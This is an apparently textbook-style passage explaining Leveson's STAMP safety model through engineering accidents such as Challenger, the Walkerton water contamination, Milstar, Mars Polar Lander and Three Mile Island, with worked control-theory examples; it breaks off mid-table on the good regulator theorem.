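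Most real systems use all three kinds, and one kind often depends on another. TCAS is an active control, but it gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder. Its designers therefore assumed that every aircraft had one, and airspace rules have to make that true. The designers also assumed that the other aircraft's pilot would not make an abrupt manoeuvre that defeats the escape manoeuvre. TCAS cannot enforce this, and Leveson treats it as a constraint on pilots and air traffic control.

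### The Challenger O-ring

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets were built in segments, and the safety constraint was that hot gas must not escape through the joints between them. When a rocket ignited, the pressure opened a tiny gap in each joint. A rubber O-ring, which was a passive control, was supposed to seal this gap, but it did not do so that day.

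An engineer using the chain model would say that the O-ring failed. That description is fair, and a better seal would have prevented the accident. Leveson prefers to say that the design did not enforce the constraint, because this leads her to ask why the designers chose this joint, why nobody found the flaw during development, and whether another design would have worked better.

Leveson's second constraint applied during operations and required NASA to respond properly to any sign that the joints were not holding the gas. Signs of trouble included gas leaking past O-rings and eroding them on earlier flights, and engineers' worries about how the rings behaved in cold weather. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but some people had known long before the accident that it did not provide real redundancy. Leveson reports that this information never reached the database at NASA's Marshall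 Space Flight Center, and that the people who decided to launch did not know it. NASA had also introduced a new putty and new leak checks without adequately verifying that the joints still met their safety constraints.

A stronger O-ring would have fixed the joint, but NASA would have been just as likely to miss signs of trouble elsewhere on the Shuttle. Leveson's description is therefore more useful, but it also makes her claim harder to refute, because after any accident an investigator can name a violated constraint and conclude that nothing enforced it. The analysis is informative only when it identifies the specific control that was missing or too weak, as it does here with the database and the flight reviews.

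### The curse of flexibility

Physical parts limit how complicated a machine can get, because they take up space, weigh something and cost money, and a rod can push only what it touches. Software has hardly any such limits. A programmer can connect any input to any output and change the connection the next day. Leveson calls this the *curse of flexibility*, because the freedom that makes computers useful also lets people build programs they cannot understand.

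A program with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible input combinations, and a computer that tests a million a second can check them all in about a second. With 60 inputs, the same computer would need more than 36,000 years. These figures ignore the order in which the inputs arrive, which is what mattered in the reactor. Testing can therefore cover only a tiny fraction of what a large program might do.

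Leveson wants engineers to constrain software as physical laws constrain physical parts. They should identify the constraints the software has to enforce and give them to the programmers as requirements. She considers missing constraints the main safety problem in computer-controlled systems. Identifying them fully is hard, and in the reactor example her own requirement for a program that moves two valves was incomplete. But even an incomplete list gives reviewers something specific to examine, and a reviewer could have found the half-open valve by asking whether "open" meant fully open.

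### When mathematics can guarantee a constraint

Control theory has an exact counterpart to enforcing a constraint. A set of states is *invariant* under a controller if the system, once inside the set, never leaves it. If every state in the set is safe, the controller enforces the constraint forever.

The reactor can serve as an illustration again, with invented numbers. Let *T* be its temperature in degrees, with a limit of 110, and let *u* be how far the water valve is open, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). Suppose that the temperature changes at this rate, in degrees per minute:

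d*T*/d*t* = 2 − 3*u* + *d*.

The reaction adds 2 degrees per minute, and water at full flow removes 3. The last term, *d*, is a *disturbance*, an influence that does not depend on the controller's information or goals, such as warm weather or a slightly stronger batch of catalyst. We assume it never exceeds 0.5 in either direction.

The temperature can pass 110 degrees only if it is still rising when it gets there, so the controller keeps the reactor safe if it always opens the valve far enough at that point to stop the rise. In the worst case, 3*u* must be at least 2.5, so the valve must be at least 83% open. Mitio Nagumo proved the general form of this result in 1942. Roughly, a system stays in a set if its motion does not point outwards at any point on the boundary.

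Waiting until the boundary would be reckless, so engineers often use a *barrier condition*, which slows the system down as it approaches. Let *h* = 110 − *T* be the remaining margin. The condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 0.1, the temperature may rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining margin. The table gives the smallest valve opening that meets this condition against the worst disturbance.

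| Temperature | Margin | Fastest permitted rise per minute | Smallest valve opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 3.0 | 0% |
| 95 | 15 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 105 | 5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 83% |

Below 80 degrees, any water flow satisfies the condition, and the range of allowed flows narrows as the temperature approaches the limit. The condition separates goals from constraints mathematically, because the controller can pursue its goal using any flow that satisfies it. If the valve sticks at 20%, the temperature can rise by up to 1.9 degrees per minute, which violates the condition once the temperature passes 91 degrees. An alarm set to the condition would therefore sound 19 degrees before the limit.

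The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The first is that the equation is right. If the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter and adds 4 degrees per minute near the limit, full cooling removes only 3 and the reactor overheats. The disturbance must also stay within its bound, because even full cooling can offset a disturbance of at most 1 degree per minute.

We also assumed that the controller knows the temperature and that the valve moves instantly. Suppose instead that the valve takes five minutes to open fully. If it is shut when the controller begins to open it, the temperature can still rise another 5.2 degrees in the worst case. A reactor at 106 degrees with its valve shut is below the limit, but the controller may be unable to keep it below the limit. The designers would have to include the valve's position in the state description and exclude that combination of temperature and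 position from the invariant set. The set of states that the controller can keep safe is therefore often smaller than the set of states that are currently safe.

Engineers can often measure a reactor or an aircraft well enough to justify such assumptions, but they can't do so for many of the constraints in STAMP. Leveson also calls NASA's decision to launch *Challenger* a problem of control, and the comparison helped her find the missing feedback. But nobody had an equation for how managers would respond to a worried engineer, or a bound on how much pressure the launch schedule could put on managers, so no theorem could have guaranteed that the constraint would hold.

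## The hierarchy of controllers, worked through on the Walkerton water contamination

Safety constraints need enforcement even where no theorem can guarantee them. In large systems, managers and regulators enforce them alongside machines, and Leveson describes all of these as controllers. A law or a budget is a control action, an inspection report is feedback, and a regulator needs the same things to do its job as a thermostat does.

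### Four conditions for control

A controller needs all four of Ashby's conditions: a goal, a means of acting on the process, a model of it and a way to observe it. A driver in thick fog still has a destination, a working steering wheel and a good idea of how the car responds, and may stay on a straight road from memory for a few seconds, but then has to see the road.

When Leveson analyses an accident, she checks the four conditions for every controller involved. A controller's goal includes the safety constraints it is responsible for enforcing. She also records the context each controller worked in, such as staff cuts or a lack of training.

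### The layers, from the legislature to the equipment

Large systems have many controllers, and Leveson arranges them in a hierarchy called the *safety control structure*. Its upper levels are those of Rasmussen and Svedung's stack, from government down to a company's staff. Below the staff, a computer often controls the physical process directly.

Constraints usually become more specific as they pass down this hierarchy. A law may require drinking water to be safe, a regulator may then set a minimum level of chlorine, and the manager of a waterworks may tell an operator to measure the chlorine every morning. Feedback passes back up when the operator writes the reading in a log, the manager summarises the log in an annual report, and the regulator uses many such reports to judge whether the standard is working. Each summary leaves out detail, so the people who write the standards know much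 less about any one well than its operator does.

Everyone in the middle of the hierarchy is both a controller and part of a process that somebody else controls. The manager controls the operator, and the regulator controls the manager. These two roles can conflict. As a controller, the manager needs to find out when something is wrong. But the manager also supplies the regulator's feedback, and reporting bad news may lead to an inspection or a dismissal, so the manager, unlike a thermostat's sensor, has a motive to withhold it.

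Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it, with channels between them. Developers have to tell operators what assumptions the design depends on, and operators have to tell developers when something does not behave as expected.

The second of these channels was missing in 1999, when the US Air Force lost a Milstar communications satellite. An engineer preparing data for the rocket's upper stage had entered a constant as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. A week before the launch, engineers at Cape Canaveral noticed that the roll rates in the flight data were much lower than expected. They had no formal way to report this to the designers in Denver, so one of them left a voice message and sent an e-mail to her supervisor, who was on holiday. The people who eventually discussed it attributed the low rates to an expected change in the data, and nobody in Denver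 asked to see a printout. On launch day another engineer noticed the low rates and ran a check, but the checking software used default constants instead of the ones on board and found nothing wrong.

### The outbreak at Walkerton

In May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure got into the drinking water of Walkerton, a farming town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Leveson analysed the accident in an appendix to her book and drew heavily on the public inquiry, whose findings cover every level from the wells to the provincial government. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002), by the judge who led the inquiry, draws on nine months of hearings and 114 witnesses, including the province's Premier.

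Seven people died. Infection was the only cause of four of these deaths and contributed to the other three, according to *The Impact on Walkerton*, a chapter of the Walkerton Inquiry's report. Investigators identified 1,346 people who had fallen ill after exposure to the town's water. Of these, 65 went into hospital, and 27 developed haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a life-threatening condition that causes kidney failure.

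The usual figure of about 2,300 illnesses is an estimate. In a separate study, investigators had found 740 sick residents, but the infection rate for the bacteria implied 1,286. They concluded that they had heard of only about 58% of cases. Dividing the 1,346 cases they knew of by 0.58 gives roughly 2,321. Food Safety News reports that half the residents became ill, but the estimate also includes people who lived elsewhere.

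### Who controlled what

The safety constraint on the whole system was that the public must not be exposed to contaminated water. The table, based on Leveson's analysis, lists each controller's part in enforcing this constraint.

| Controller | What it controlled | Its safety constraint | Feedback it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial government | The ministries | Give regulators enough money and legal authority, and check that they do their job | Reports on how the ministries and the water systems were doing |
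| Ministry of the Environment | Local waterworks | Enforce the rules for water systems and make sure that operators are competent | Inspections and test results |
| Local health unit | The public's exposure to bad water | Follow up bad test results and tell people to boil their water when necessary | Test results, inspection reports, news from doctors and hospitals |
| Elected commissioners of the water utility | The utility's general manager | Oversee operations so that nothing compromises water quality | The manager's reports and copies of inspection reports |
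| General manager and foreman | The wells and the chlorine equipment | Add enough chlorine to kill bacteria, and measure how much is left | Chlorine readings and test results |

The federal government issued guidelines to the provinces, and the Ministry of Health supervised the local health units. Laboratories tested the water, so they were part of the feedback channel for several controllers.

### The wells and the operators

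The physical process consisted of three wells, the pipes and the people who drank the water. The bacteria entered through Well 5, which drew water from fractured rock only 5 to 8 metres below the surface. In late April a farmer had spread manure nearby, following accepted practice. Between 8 and 12 May, 134 millimetres of rain fell and washed bacteria into the rock. Leveson calls the rain a disturbance and says no physical component failed.

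Stan Koebel, the utility's general manager, and his brother Frank, the foreman, had to use chlorine to keep the bacteria out of the pipes. Chlorine gets used up as it reacts with bacteria and other organic matter, so operators measure the *residual*, the amount still in the water after 15 minutes. The ministry required a residual of at least 0.5 milligrams per litre.

Invented numbers show why measuring the chlorine residual matters. Suppose that clean well water uses up 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, so a dose of 0.7 leaves a residual of 0.5. If manure raises the demand to 2 milligrams, the same dose leaves nothing, and live bacteria enter the pipes. O'Connor thought it very likely that the contamination would have overwhelmed even the dose that normally left 0.5, so adding the correct amount every day would not have been enough. Someone also had to notice that the residual was gone,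 turn off the well and warn the town.

The operators had been inventing their readings for more than 20 years. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Role of the Public Utilities Commission Operators*, they measured the chlorine residual about once a week and usually wrote 0.5 or 0.75 on the daily sheets. Ministry inspectors' nine readings from 1991, 1995 and 1998 ranged from 0.12 to 0.40 and averaged 0.27. Stan Koebel acknowledged that nearly all the entries for 1999 were false. For the ministry's annual report on 1998, he averaged that year's mostly false entries and got 0.60. On 13 and 14 May 2000, Frank Koebel visited Well 5, took no reading and made false entries.

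At the other two wells, the staff often estimated the chlorine residual from a gauge on the chlorine equipment. The gauge showed how much chlorine was going in, but the residual is what remains after some of it is used up in the water, so the staff were observing their own control action instead of the process.

They also mislabelled the samples they sent to the laboratory each week. They were supposed to fill two of the four bottles for each well from the pipes in town. Instead they often filled one of these at the well and the other at the office or Stan Koebel's home, so the laboratory could not detect a problem elsewhere in the pipes. Stan Koebel attributed the practice to "complacency", and Frank said that he "didn't need the aggravation".

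O'Connor concluded that three sample bottles from 15 May, labelled as coming from Well 7 and a street address, had probably all come from the utility's workshop, close to Well 5, so anyone who trusted the labels would have suspected the wrong well.

Both brothers believed that the untreated water was safe, and they often drank it themselves. Neither knew that finding *E. coli*, the species that includes the outbreak's most dangerous bacteria, meant that drinking water was unsafe. They had qualified for their licences through experience, without taking an examination. Ontario required 40 hours of training a year, and Stan Koebel counted a marketing course towards it. Residents also complained about the taste of chlorine and asked him to use less. All this helps explain the low chlorine doses but not the false entries, which suggest that the brothers knew what the ministry wanted to see.

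### The commissioners, the health unit and the laboratory

The commissioners dealt mainly with the utility's finances, knew little about water, and believed that the town's supply was safe. In 1998 they received an inspection report of *E. coli* in a significant number of treated samples. Leveson writes that they asked Stan Koebel for an explanation, but according to O'Connor they did not. Both agree that the commissioners accepted his promise to fix the problems and never checked whether he had. All their information about the utility's daily work depended on him, although O'Connor points out that they could have hired a consultant.

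The health unit believed it would hear about any bad test result. Until 1996, government laboratories tested the town's water and shared the results with the relevant agencies. When the province handed this work to private laboratories, the health unit asked the ministry whether it would still receive bad results, and the ministry said yes. In the first four months of 2000, a private laboratory told the ministry five times that it had found coliforms, a sign that surface water was getting in. The ministry phoned the utility, accepted its assurances and did not tell the health unit.

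The health unit was notified only of bad results, so when it heard nothing, it could not tell whether the water was clean or the reporting had failed. If reports had been due every week, including the good weeks, a missing report would have been a warning.

In May the utility switched to another firm, A&L Canada Laboratories. On 17 May, A&L told Stan Koebel that it had found *E. coli*, but it did not tell the ministry or the health unit. A&L did not know of the guideline that laboratories should notify the ministry, and it considered the results confidential to its client. The health unit learned of the results on 23 May.

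By then the health unit's staff had been investigating for four days. They suspected food at first, because people usually catch this strain of *E. coli* from meat, and some of the sick lived outside Walkerton. They asked Stan Koebel about the water twice on 19 May and twice on 20 May. He did not mention the test results, or that Well 7 had been pumping water without chlorine for several days. On 21 May, after a hospital had confirmed the strain in a patient, the health unit advised people over local radio to boil their water.

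One utility employee, Robert McKay, did try to bypass his manager, Stan Koebel. On 20 May he phoned the ministry's emergency centre anonymously and said that samples from the town had failed their tests. The centre then phoned Koebel, who led its staff to believe that the only recent bad results came from a construction site.

The health unit, the emergency centre and the commissioners all relied on the manager for information about the water, so they were not independent checks. Redundant feedback paths that share a source can fail together, just as two relief valves can when one maintenance crew neglects both. Leveson therefore lists multiple reporting paths among the ministry's safety requirements, though a second path would have helped only if it bypassed the manager.

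### The ministry and the province

The Ministry of the Environment knew about the contamination risk at Well 5 before approving it. In 1978, officials met the utility and the town because tests had found bacteria from human or animal waste in the water. The utility agreed to keep the chlorine residual at 0.5 mg/L and record it every day, but the ministry did not make this a condition of its approval in 1979. By the mid-1990s, the staff overseeing Walkerton no longer had ready access to important documents about the well's history. The people running and inspecting the well 20 years after its development did not understand the weakness its developers had recognized. This was the reverse of the satellite accident, in which the operators noticed a problem but could not get word of it to the developers.

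The ministry's inspectors had no instructions to look up a well's history or to examine its daily sheets carefully. O'Connor concluded that a proper look at the sheets would have exposed the false entries. A real chlorine residual varies, so the same reading every day for a month is almost impossible. An inspector had noticed a mismatch in 1979, when he measured 0.3 and the utility had recorded 0.5.

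The utility also knew about a week in advance when inspectors were coming. According to the Walkerton Inquiry, Stan Koebel used the time before the 1991 inspection to have the pumphouses cleaned and the chlorine set high enough. The inspector still measured chlorine levels of only 0.3 and 0.35.

The inspectors found other faults, but the ministry did little to get them corrected. The utility was taking too few samples in 1991, 1995 and 1998, and each time the ministry told it to take more. In 1997 the ministry put Walkerton on a list of towns due to receive a legally binding order, then took it off the list when Stan Koebel promised to comply. He did not, and the ministry threatened an order again in 1998. The Inquiry concluded that he thought the requirements were important, but not important enough for the ministry to enforce. Some of the ministry's local staff did not know that *E. coli*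 could kill.

The provincial government, above the ministry, had to provide money, laws and oversight. It cut the ministry's staff by more than 750, or over 30%, according to O'Connor; Leveson puts the cut at 900 out of 2,400. It also privatised routine water testing without a law requiring laboratories to report bad results to the health authorities. The guideline had worked well enough while government laboratories did the tests. Leveson writes that the law required the ministry to pass bad results on to the health unit, but one of O'Connor's main findings is that no such law existed, and his account is more reliable on this point.

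In 1997 the Minister of Health asked the Minister of the Environment to consider such a law, but he declined, saying the guideline was sufficient. The government had also set up a Red Tape Commission to reduce regulation, and O'Connor found that this discouraged officials from proposing new rules.

Leveson faults the province for setting up no feedback on the effects of its changes. The province had no systematic measurement, but it did receive many warnings. Senior officials and ministers heard before the cuts were made that the cuts could endanger public health, and in January 2000 ministry staff wrote that nobody could any longer be sure of hearing about bad water. O'Connor found evidence that those responsible considered the risks manageable, but no evidence that they had properly assessed them. By Leveson's account, when one memo warned that the cuts could expose the ministry to lawsuits,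 the government responded by passing a bill that protected the ministry from them. More feedback might not have changed much at this level, because the government already had information that it chose not to act on.

### A structure that changed over time

Leveson compares the control structure as designed with the one that existed in 2000, by which time many of the feedback loops had disappeared. Besides the government laboratories, the province had ended its programme for monitoring drinking water and disbanded a committee that reviewed environmental standards.

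Other parts of the structure changed without anyone deciding to change them. The commissioners had once overseen the utility effectively, but over the years they paid more attention to budgets and knew less about water. The town council still relied on them for oversight. Farming around the town also grew more intensive, and nobody checked whether the wells could still cope with the manure. In each case, one part of the system changed and another did not adjust. For this reason, Leveson (2004) used Ontario's water system as a design exercise in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*. She added computer simulations to STPA so that designers could examine how controls might weaken over the years.

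### The argument that the operators alone were to blame

Stan Koebel and his brother were certainly at fault. They later admitted falsifying reports, and Food Safety News reports that one went to jail for a year and the other served house arrest. But the provincial government argued at the inquiry that Stan Koebel or the utility was solely responsible and that nobody else could have prevented the outbreak. O'Connor's estimates of what would have happened if particular people had acted differently do not support that argument.

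If Stan Koebel had told the truth on 19 May, the health unit would have issued its warning that day, and 300 to 400 people, between 13% and 17% of the estimated total, would have avoided falling ill. If the laboratory had notified the health authorities on 17 May, the warning would also have come by 19 May, and roughly the same people would have benefited. O'Connor thought a warning by 19 May was unlikely to have saved any lives.

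Daily chlorine readings at Well 5 would very likely have made the outbreak much smaller. Continuous monitors, which measure chlorine and the cloudiness of the water automatically, would have prevented it. O'Connor assumed that the monitors would have included an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, since nobody staffed the well around the clock. He held the ministry responsible for the lack of monitors, because the operators did not have the training to know that Well 5 needed them.

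These estimates support Leveson's view that looking only at the operators would have missed the most effective remedy. They are weaker evidence for STAMP itself. The inquiry traced the causes up to the Cabinet without using her model, and she took many of her facts from its report. Her analysis arranges those facts so that it is easy to see what each controller lacked, but it does not show that investigators need STAMP to find them.

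### Time lags

Feedback can be accurate and still come too late. In the book's appendix on simulation, Leveson gives the example of a ship that responds slowly to its rudder. A helmsman who sees no effect may turn the rudder further, and the ship then swings too far.

Walkerton had five ways to find out that its water was bad, with very different delays.

| Source of feedback | Typical delay | What happened at Walkerton |
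|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitor | Almost none | Nobody had installed one at Well 5 |
| Daily chlorine reading | Up to a day | Frank Koebel took no reading on 13 or 14 May |
| Weekly laboratory samples | Up to a week, plus at least 24 hours for the test | Samples taken on 15 May; results reached the manager on 17 May and the health unit on 23 May |
| Sick people | Usually three or four days before symptoms, plus time for diagnosis | First public signs on 18 May; warning on 21 May |
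| Ministry inspection | Several years | The last was in February 1998, and the ministry had not scheduled another |

The bacteria entered the system on or shortly after 12 May, and the utility turned off Well 5 on 15 May for unrelated reasons. Only the two fastest kinds of feedback could have revealed the problem while the well was still pumping. By the time the laboratory reported, many people had drunk the water. This may be why O'Connor thought an earlier warning would have prevented illnesses but probably no deaths.

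The delay also made accurate chlorine readings misleading. On 19 May Stan Koebel began to flush the pipes and add large amounts of chlorine. The readings he reported to the health unit the next day somewhat reassured its staff. But people falling ill that day had probably drunk the water several days earlier, so a good reading on 20 May could not rule out the water as the cause.

Acting sooner on weaker evidence also has drawbacks. O'Connor noted that unnecessary boil-water warnings are disruptive and may lead people to ignore later ones. He did not fault the health unit for waiting until 21 May. Faster feedback reduces this problem because the controller does not have to choose between acting late and acting on a guess.

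Control actions also moved slowly down the hierarchy. From 1994, Ontario's guidelines called for continuous monitoring at wells that surface water could enter, such as Well 5. By 2000 this requirement had still not reached the Koebels. The ministry had no programme for applying new requirements to old wells, and it had not instructed its inspectors to tell operators about the monitoring requirement.

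### Two controllers of one process

When two controllers share a process, each may assume the other is dealing with a problem. The utility, its commissioners, the town council and the local health inspector all received copies of the ministry's 1998 inspection report. The health inspector read his copy and filed it, assuming the ministry would follow up, while the council assumed the utility would. The ministry told the utility what to correct but did not go back to check.

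Leveson calls this a coordination problem in an area of overlapping control, and thinks both the ministry and the health inspector should have followed up. O'Connor, however, found that the inspector had done all that anyone expected of him, because he had no written instructions on what to do with such a report. Both views suggest writing down who acts on a bad report and who checks that they have done so.

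A gap between two controllers' responsibilities can have the same effect. Leveson notes that neither the Ministry of the Environment nor the Ministry of Health took responsibility for a law on reporting bad test results, although officials in both had raised concerns. In the satellite accident, several people saw the strange roll rates, but nobody was responsible for monitoring the software once it was on the rocket.

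Two controllers can also give conflicting commands. In 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told one crew to descend, while TCAS, the onboard collision warning system, issued a command to climb. TCAS on the other aircraft had issued a command to descend. The first crew obeyed the air traffic controller, so both aircraft descended, and 71 people died in the collision. Either the air traffic controller's command or the TCAS commands alone could have kept the aircraft apart. Designers have to decide in advance which command takes priority, and make sure that everyone who might receive both knows which one to follow.

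### Whether control means command from above

A common objection to Leveson's model is that it presents safety as something people at the top impose on people at the bottom. The objection is associated with the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel and his Safety-II approach. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he argues that safety specialists have spent too long studying the few times things go wrong. Things usually go right because people adapt to conditions that no procedure fully anticipates. If managers respond to every accident with tighter rules, they may remove the flexibility that normally keeps the system working.

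In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson replies to Hollnagel that she uses "control" broadly, to include incentives, culture and the design of equipment as well as orders. A constraint leaves people free to decide how to meet it. Her model also allows for systems that change, since she describes an accident as the failure of an adaptive process to keep a system within its safety constraints as its performance changes.

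Walkerton supports her on the first point. Officials already knew that the government would not welcome a reporting law, so the Red Tape Commission did not need to forbid them to propose one. Stan Koebel learned how seriously to take the ministry's requirements from its failure to enforce them. Both influences on behaviour were strong but involved no direct order, so an analysis of commands alone would have missed them.

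Walkerton is also an awkward case for anyone who wants to learn mainly from what goes right. The operators had adapted their work to save time and please customers who disliked chlorine, and for more than 20 years this seemed to work. Each uneventful year gave them another reason to think the water didn't need treating. An observer studying how the utility managed with so little chlorine might have concluded that it was well run.

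But Hollnagel's side can point to people who protected themselves or others without waiting for instructions. On 19 May, a children's doctor in a nearby town contacted the health unit because she suspected *E. coli* in two patients. The same day, a care home in Walkerton decided to boil its water or use bottled water, two days before the official warning. A control structure that left no room for such initiative would have been worse. The existing structure would have been better if it had made more use of it, for example by having the ministry's emergency centre ask the laboratory, as well as the manager, about McKay's anonymous report.

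Under Leveson's broad definition, anything that influences behaviour is a control, so the residents who asked for less chlorine were also controlling the operators, in a way that made the water less safe. The definition does not distinguish these influences from those set up to keep the water clean. An analyst has to ask whether each influence enforces or weakens a safety constraint, and whether anyone is responsible for noticing when it changes.

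## Process models: what a controller must know about what it controls

Leveson uses the term *process model* for what a controller believes about the current state of the process it controls and how it expects that process to respond. At Walkerton, for example, the health unit first suspected that food was causing the illness, and the utility's commissioners had long believed that the town's water was safe. Having a model of the process is one of Ashby's four conditions for control. According to Leveson, accidents most often happen because the model no longer matches the process, particularly when no component has failed.

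### What a process model contains

In Leveson's account, every process model contains the relations that must hold among the system's variables, the current values of those variables, and the ways the process can change state. Engineers may build this information into a program, or an operator may carry it in her head. The table shows it for a thermostat and the batch reactor, using the same invented figures as before.

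| Content | Thermostat | Batch reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Required relations | The room stays between 19 and 21 degrees | The temperature stays below 110 degrees |
| Current state | Latest temperature reading, heating on or off | Temperature, opening of the water valve, whether catalyst is in the reactor |
| Ways the state can change | The room warms with the heating on and cools with it off | The reaction adds 2 degrees a minute, and full cooling removes 3 |

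A controller can fail because of an error in one row, even if the other two are right. Suppose the reactor's computer has the correct limit and the correct temperature, but its programmers thought that full cooling removes 5 degrees a minute. At 110 degrees the computer opens the valve halfway. It calculates that this will remove 2.5 degrees a minute, enough to offset both the reaction and the worst disturbance. The water removes only 1.5, so the temperature can keep rising by a degree a minute.

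How much detail a process model needs depends on the controller's job. The manager of an oil refinery has to know the condition of its safety equipment, how well the staff are trained and whether they follow the safety rules. The head of the oil company knows far less about any one refinery but needs a general understanding of them all. No model is complete, but Leveson says it should be complete enough that a controller relying on it will not violate any safety constraint.

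Developers also need models, including a model of their own work. Before the Milstar launch, nobody was testing the software with the actual flight data, and each group involved in testing thought that another group was doing it.

Leveson distinguishes the process model from the *control algorithm*, the procedure by which a controller chooses its actions. In a simple machine the two are hard to tell apart. For example, the reactor's computer had either a bad rule about faults or a model that left out what happens when fresh catalyst is added with too little cooling, and the repair is the same under both descriptions. The distinction matters more for people, because training operators in a procedure will not help if they already follow it but are wrong about the state of the plant.

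### Supervising automation takes a second model

A person who supervises an automatic controller needs models of both the process and the automation. An Airbus A320 accident at Bangalore, India, shows why. Each pilot had a flight director, a display that guides steering, and on this aircraft the flight directors also affected how the automation managed speed. During the approach, one pilot switched his off and assumed the copilot would do the same. If both had been off, the autothrottle would have controlled the airspeed, as recommended for an approach. But the copilot's flight director was still on, so when the crew selected a lower altitude, the aircraft entered a different mode, called open descent, which contributed to its crashing short of the runway.

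A pilot could understand perfectly how an A320 loses speed and still make this mistake, because the mistake was about what the computer would do. The pilots at Cali also misunderstood their computer, because they did not know how it labelled radio beacons. Leveson cites surveys that found many operators of highly automated systems did not understand how the automation worked.

Supervisors do better if they can also observe the process directly, because otherwise a single fault in the automation can give both controllers wrong information. Leveson also argues that software can be safety-critical even if it only gives advice, contrary to a common argument. People act on the advice, so a wrong model in the software can cause an accident.

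### How models go wrong

Some process models are wrong from the start. The first Ariane 5 rocket, lost shortly after launch in 1996, carried navigation software from the Ariane 4, which had flown a different trajectory. One of the software's assumptions no longer held on the new rocket.

Other models start out right but go out of date because nothing updates them. At Cali the cockpit displays omitted waypoints behind the aircraft, so the crew did not realise they had already passed the one they were looking for. In 1998 ground controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the sun, partly because nobody had told them that the procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes had changed.

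False feedback can be worse than none, because it gives the controller no sign that its model is wrong. On the Ariane 5, the navigation unit sent an error message, which the steering software processed as flight data. The software then commanded the engine nozzles as if the rocket were pointing in a different direction. Even good instruments supply only measurements, from which the controller has to infer the true state. TCAS, for example, calculates the distance to another aircraft from a radio message's round-trip time.

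Feedback can also be accurate but late, as it was at Walkerton. Leveson distinguishes delays before a command takes effect from delays before the controller finds out about the effect, because they require different predictions. The controller has to predict when it will need to act if the process responds slowly, and when its last action will have taken effect if the feedback arrives slowly.

### Mars Polar Lander

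NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, during its descent. Its engines had to slow the descent until the legs touched down and then stop promptly, since further thrust could have tipped the lander over. Magnetic sensors in the legs were meant to signal touchdown.

The accident probably began about 1,500 metres up, when the legs unfolded. The jolt produced a brief false signal, and the software stored it as a touchdown. Nothing happened at first, because the software was not yet supposed to act on touchdown signals. At 40 metres it began to do so, found the stored signal and shut the engines down. The lander was then falling at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars adds 3.7 metres per second every second, so it would have hit the ground at

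√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second,

about nine times the planned speed of 2.4.

This account is a reconstruction, because the lander sent no data during its descent. Investigators could call the early shutdown only the most probable cause of the loss. Leveson writes more confidently that the software misinterpreted noise from the sensor.

Engineers on the project knew that the sensors could give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the requirements they gave the programmers did not mention it. The programmers' model of the lander was therefore incomplete, and so was the software's. Leveson counts this as an accident in which every component met its requirements, though that is debatable for the software. It was supposed to not use the leg sensors until the lander was close to the ground. It took no action before then, but the signal it then acted on was from much earlier.

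The software already had enough information to avoid the error, though a more reliable sensor might also have helped. It began to act on touchdown signals at 40 metres because the lander's radar had measured that height. If the process model had included the fact that a lander 40 metres up cannot be on the ground, the software could have rejected the stored signal. More simply, it could have erased any earlier touchdown signals when the lander reached 40 metres.

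### The valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pressure in a reactor at Three Mile Island rose, and a relief valve opened automatically to reduce it. When the pressure had fallen far enough, the control system cut power to the valve, which should have closed it, but the valve stuck open. A lamp on the control panel went out when the power was cut, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

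Leveson's 2004 paper wrongly lists Three Mile Island among accidents in which operators told a valve to open and it did not. The valve there was told to close and stayed open. Her point about the feedback is still correct. The operators needed to know what the valve had done, but the lamp they relied on showed only what the control system had told it to do. The staff at Walkerton made the same mistake with their chlorine gauge.

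The operators' model had a second error, in how the variables were related. They judged how much water was in the reactor from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. A high level normally meant plenty of water. But the open valve was at the top of this tank, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators' reading of the level was correct, but it no longer indicated how much water the reactor had. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling when the reactor needed more of it.

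The operators did have one sign that the valve was open, a high temperature in the pipe beyond it. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, and they had grown used to high readings there.

Older machines gave their operators more of this kind of evidence. Leveson uses the researcher Richard Cook's example of the pressure gauge in the cab of a steam train. The flicker of its needle showed the driver that the engine's valves were opening and closing, that the gauge was connected and that the needle could move freely. Once wires replaced such direct links, designers had to decide in advance what operators would need to see. A designer who does not expect a valve to stick has no reason to fit a lamp that shows whether it has stuck.

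### The good regulator theorem

Leveson supports her claim that every controller must contain a model by citing a mathematical result from cybernetics. Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that regulation requires building a model.

Their proof uses three variables. *S* is the state of the system, *R* is what the regulator does, and *Z* is the outcome, which *S* and *R* together determine by a fixed rule. Each state of the system has a fixed probability. A regulator is a list of the probabilities with which it takes each action in each state. It succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by the *entropy* of *Z*:

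H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. It does not measure whether the outcome is good. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that would score perfectly by reliably heating a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit.

For example, imagine a house where half of all days are cold and half are warm, and the heating is either on or off. The house is comfortable on cold days with the heating on and on warm days with it off. Otherwise it is too cold or too hot. The table compares three regulators that always leave the heating off on warm days.

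| Chance that the regulator heats the house on a cold day | Comfortable | Too cold | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 0.81 bits |
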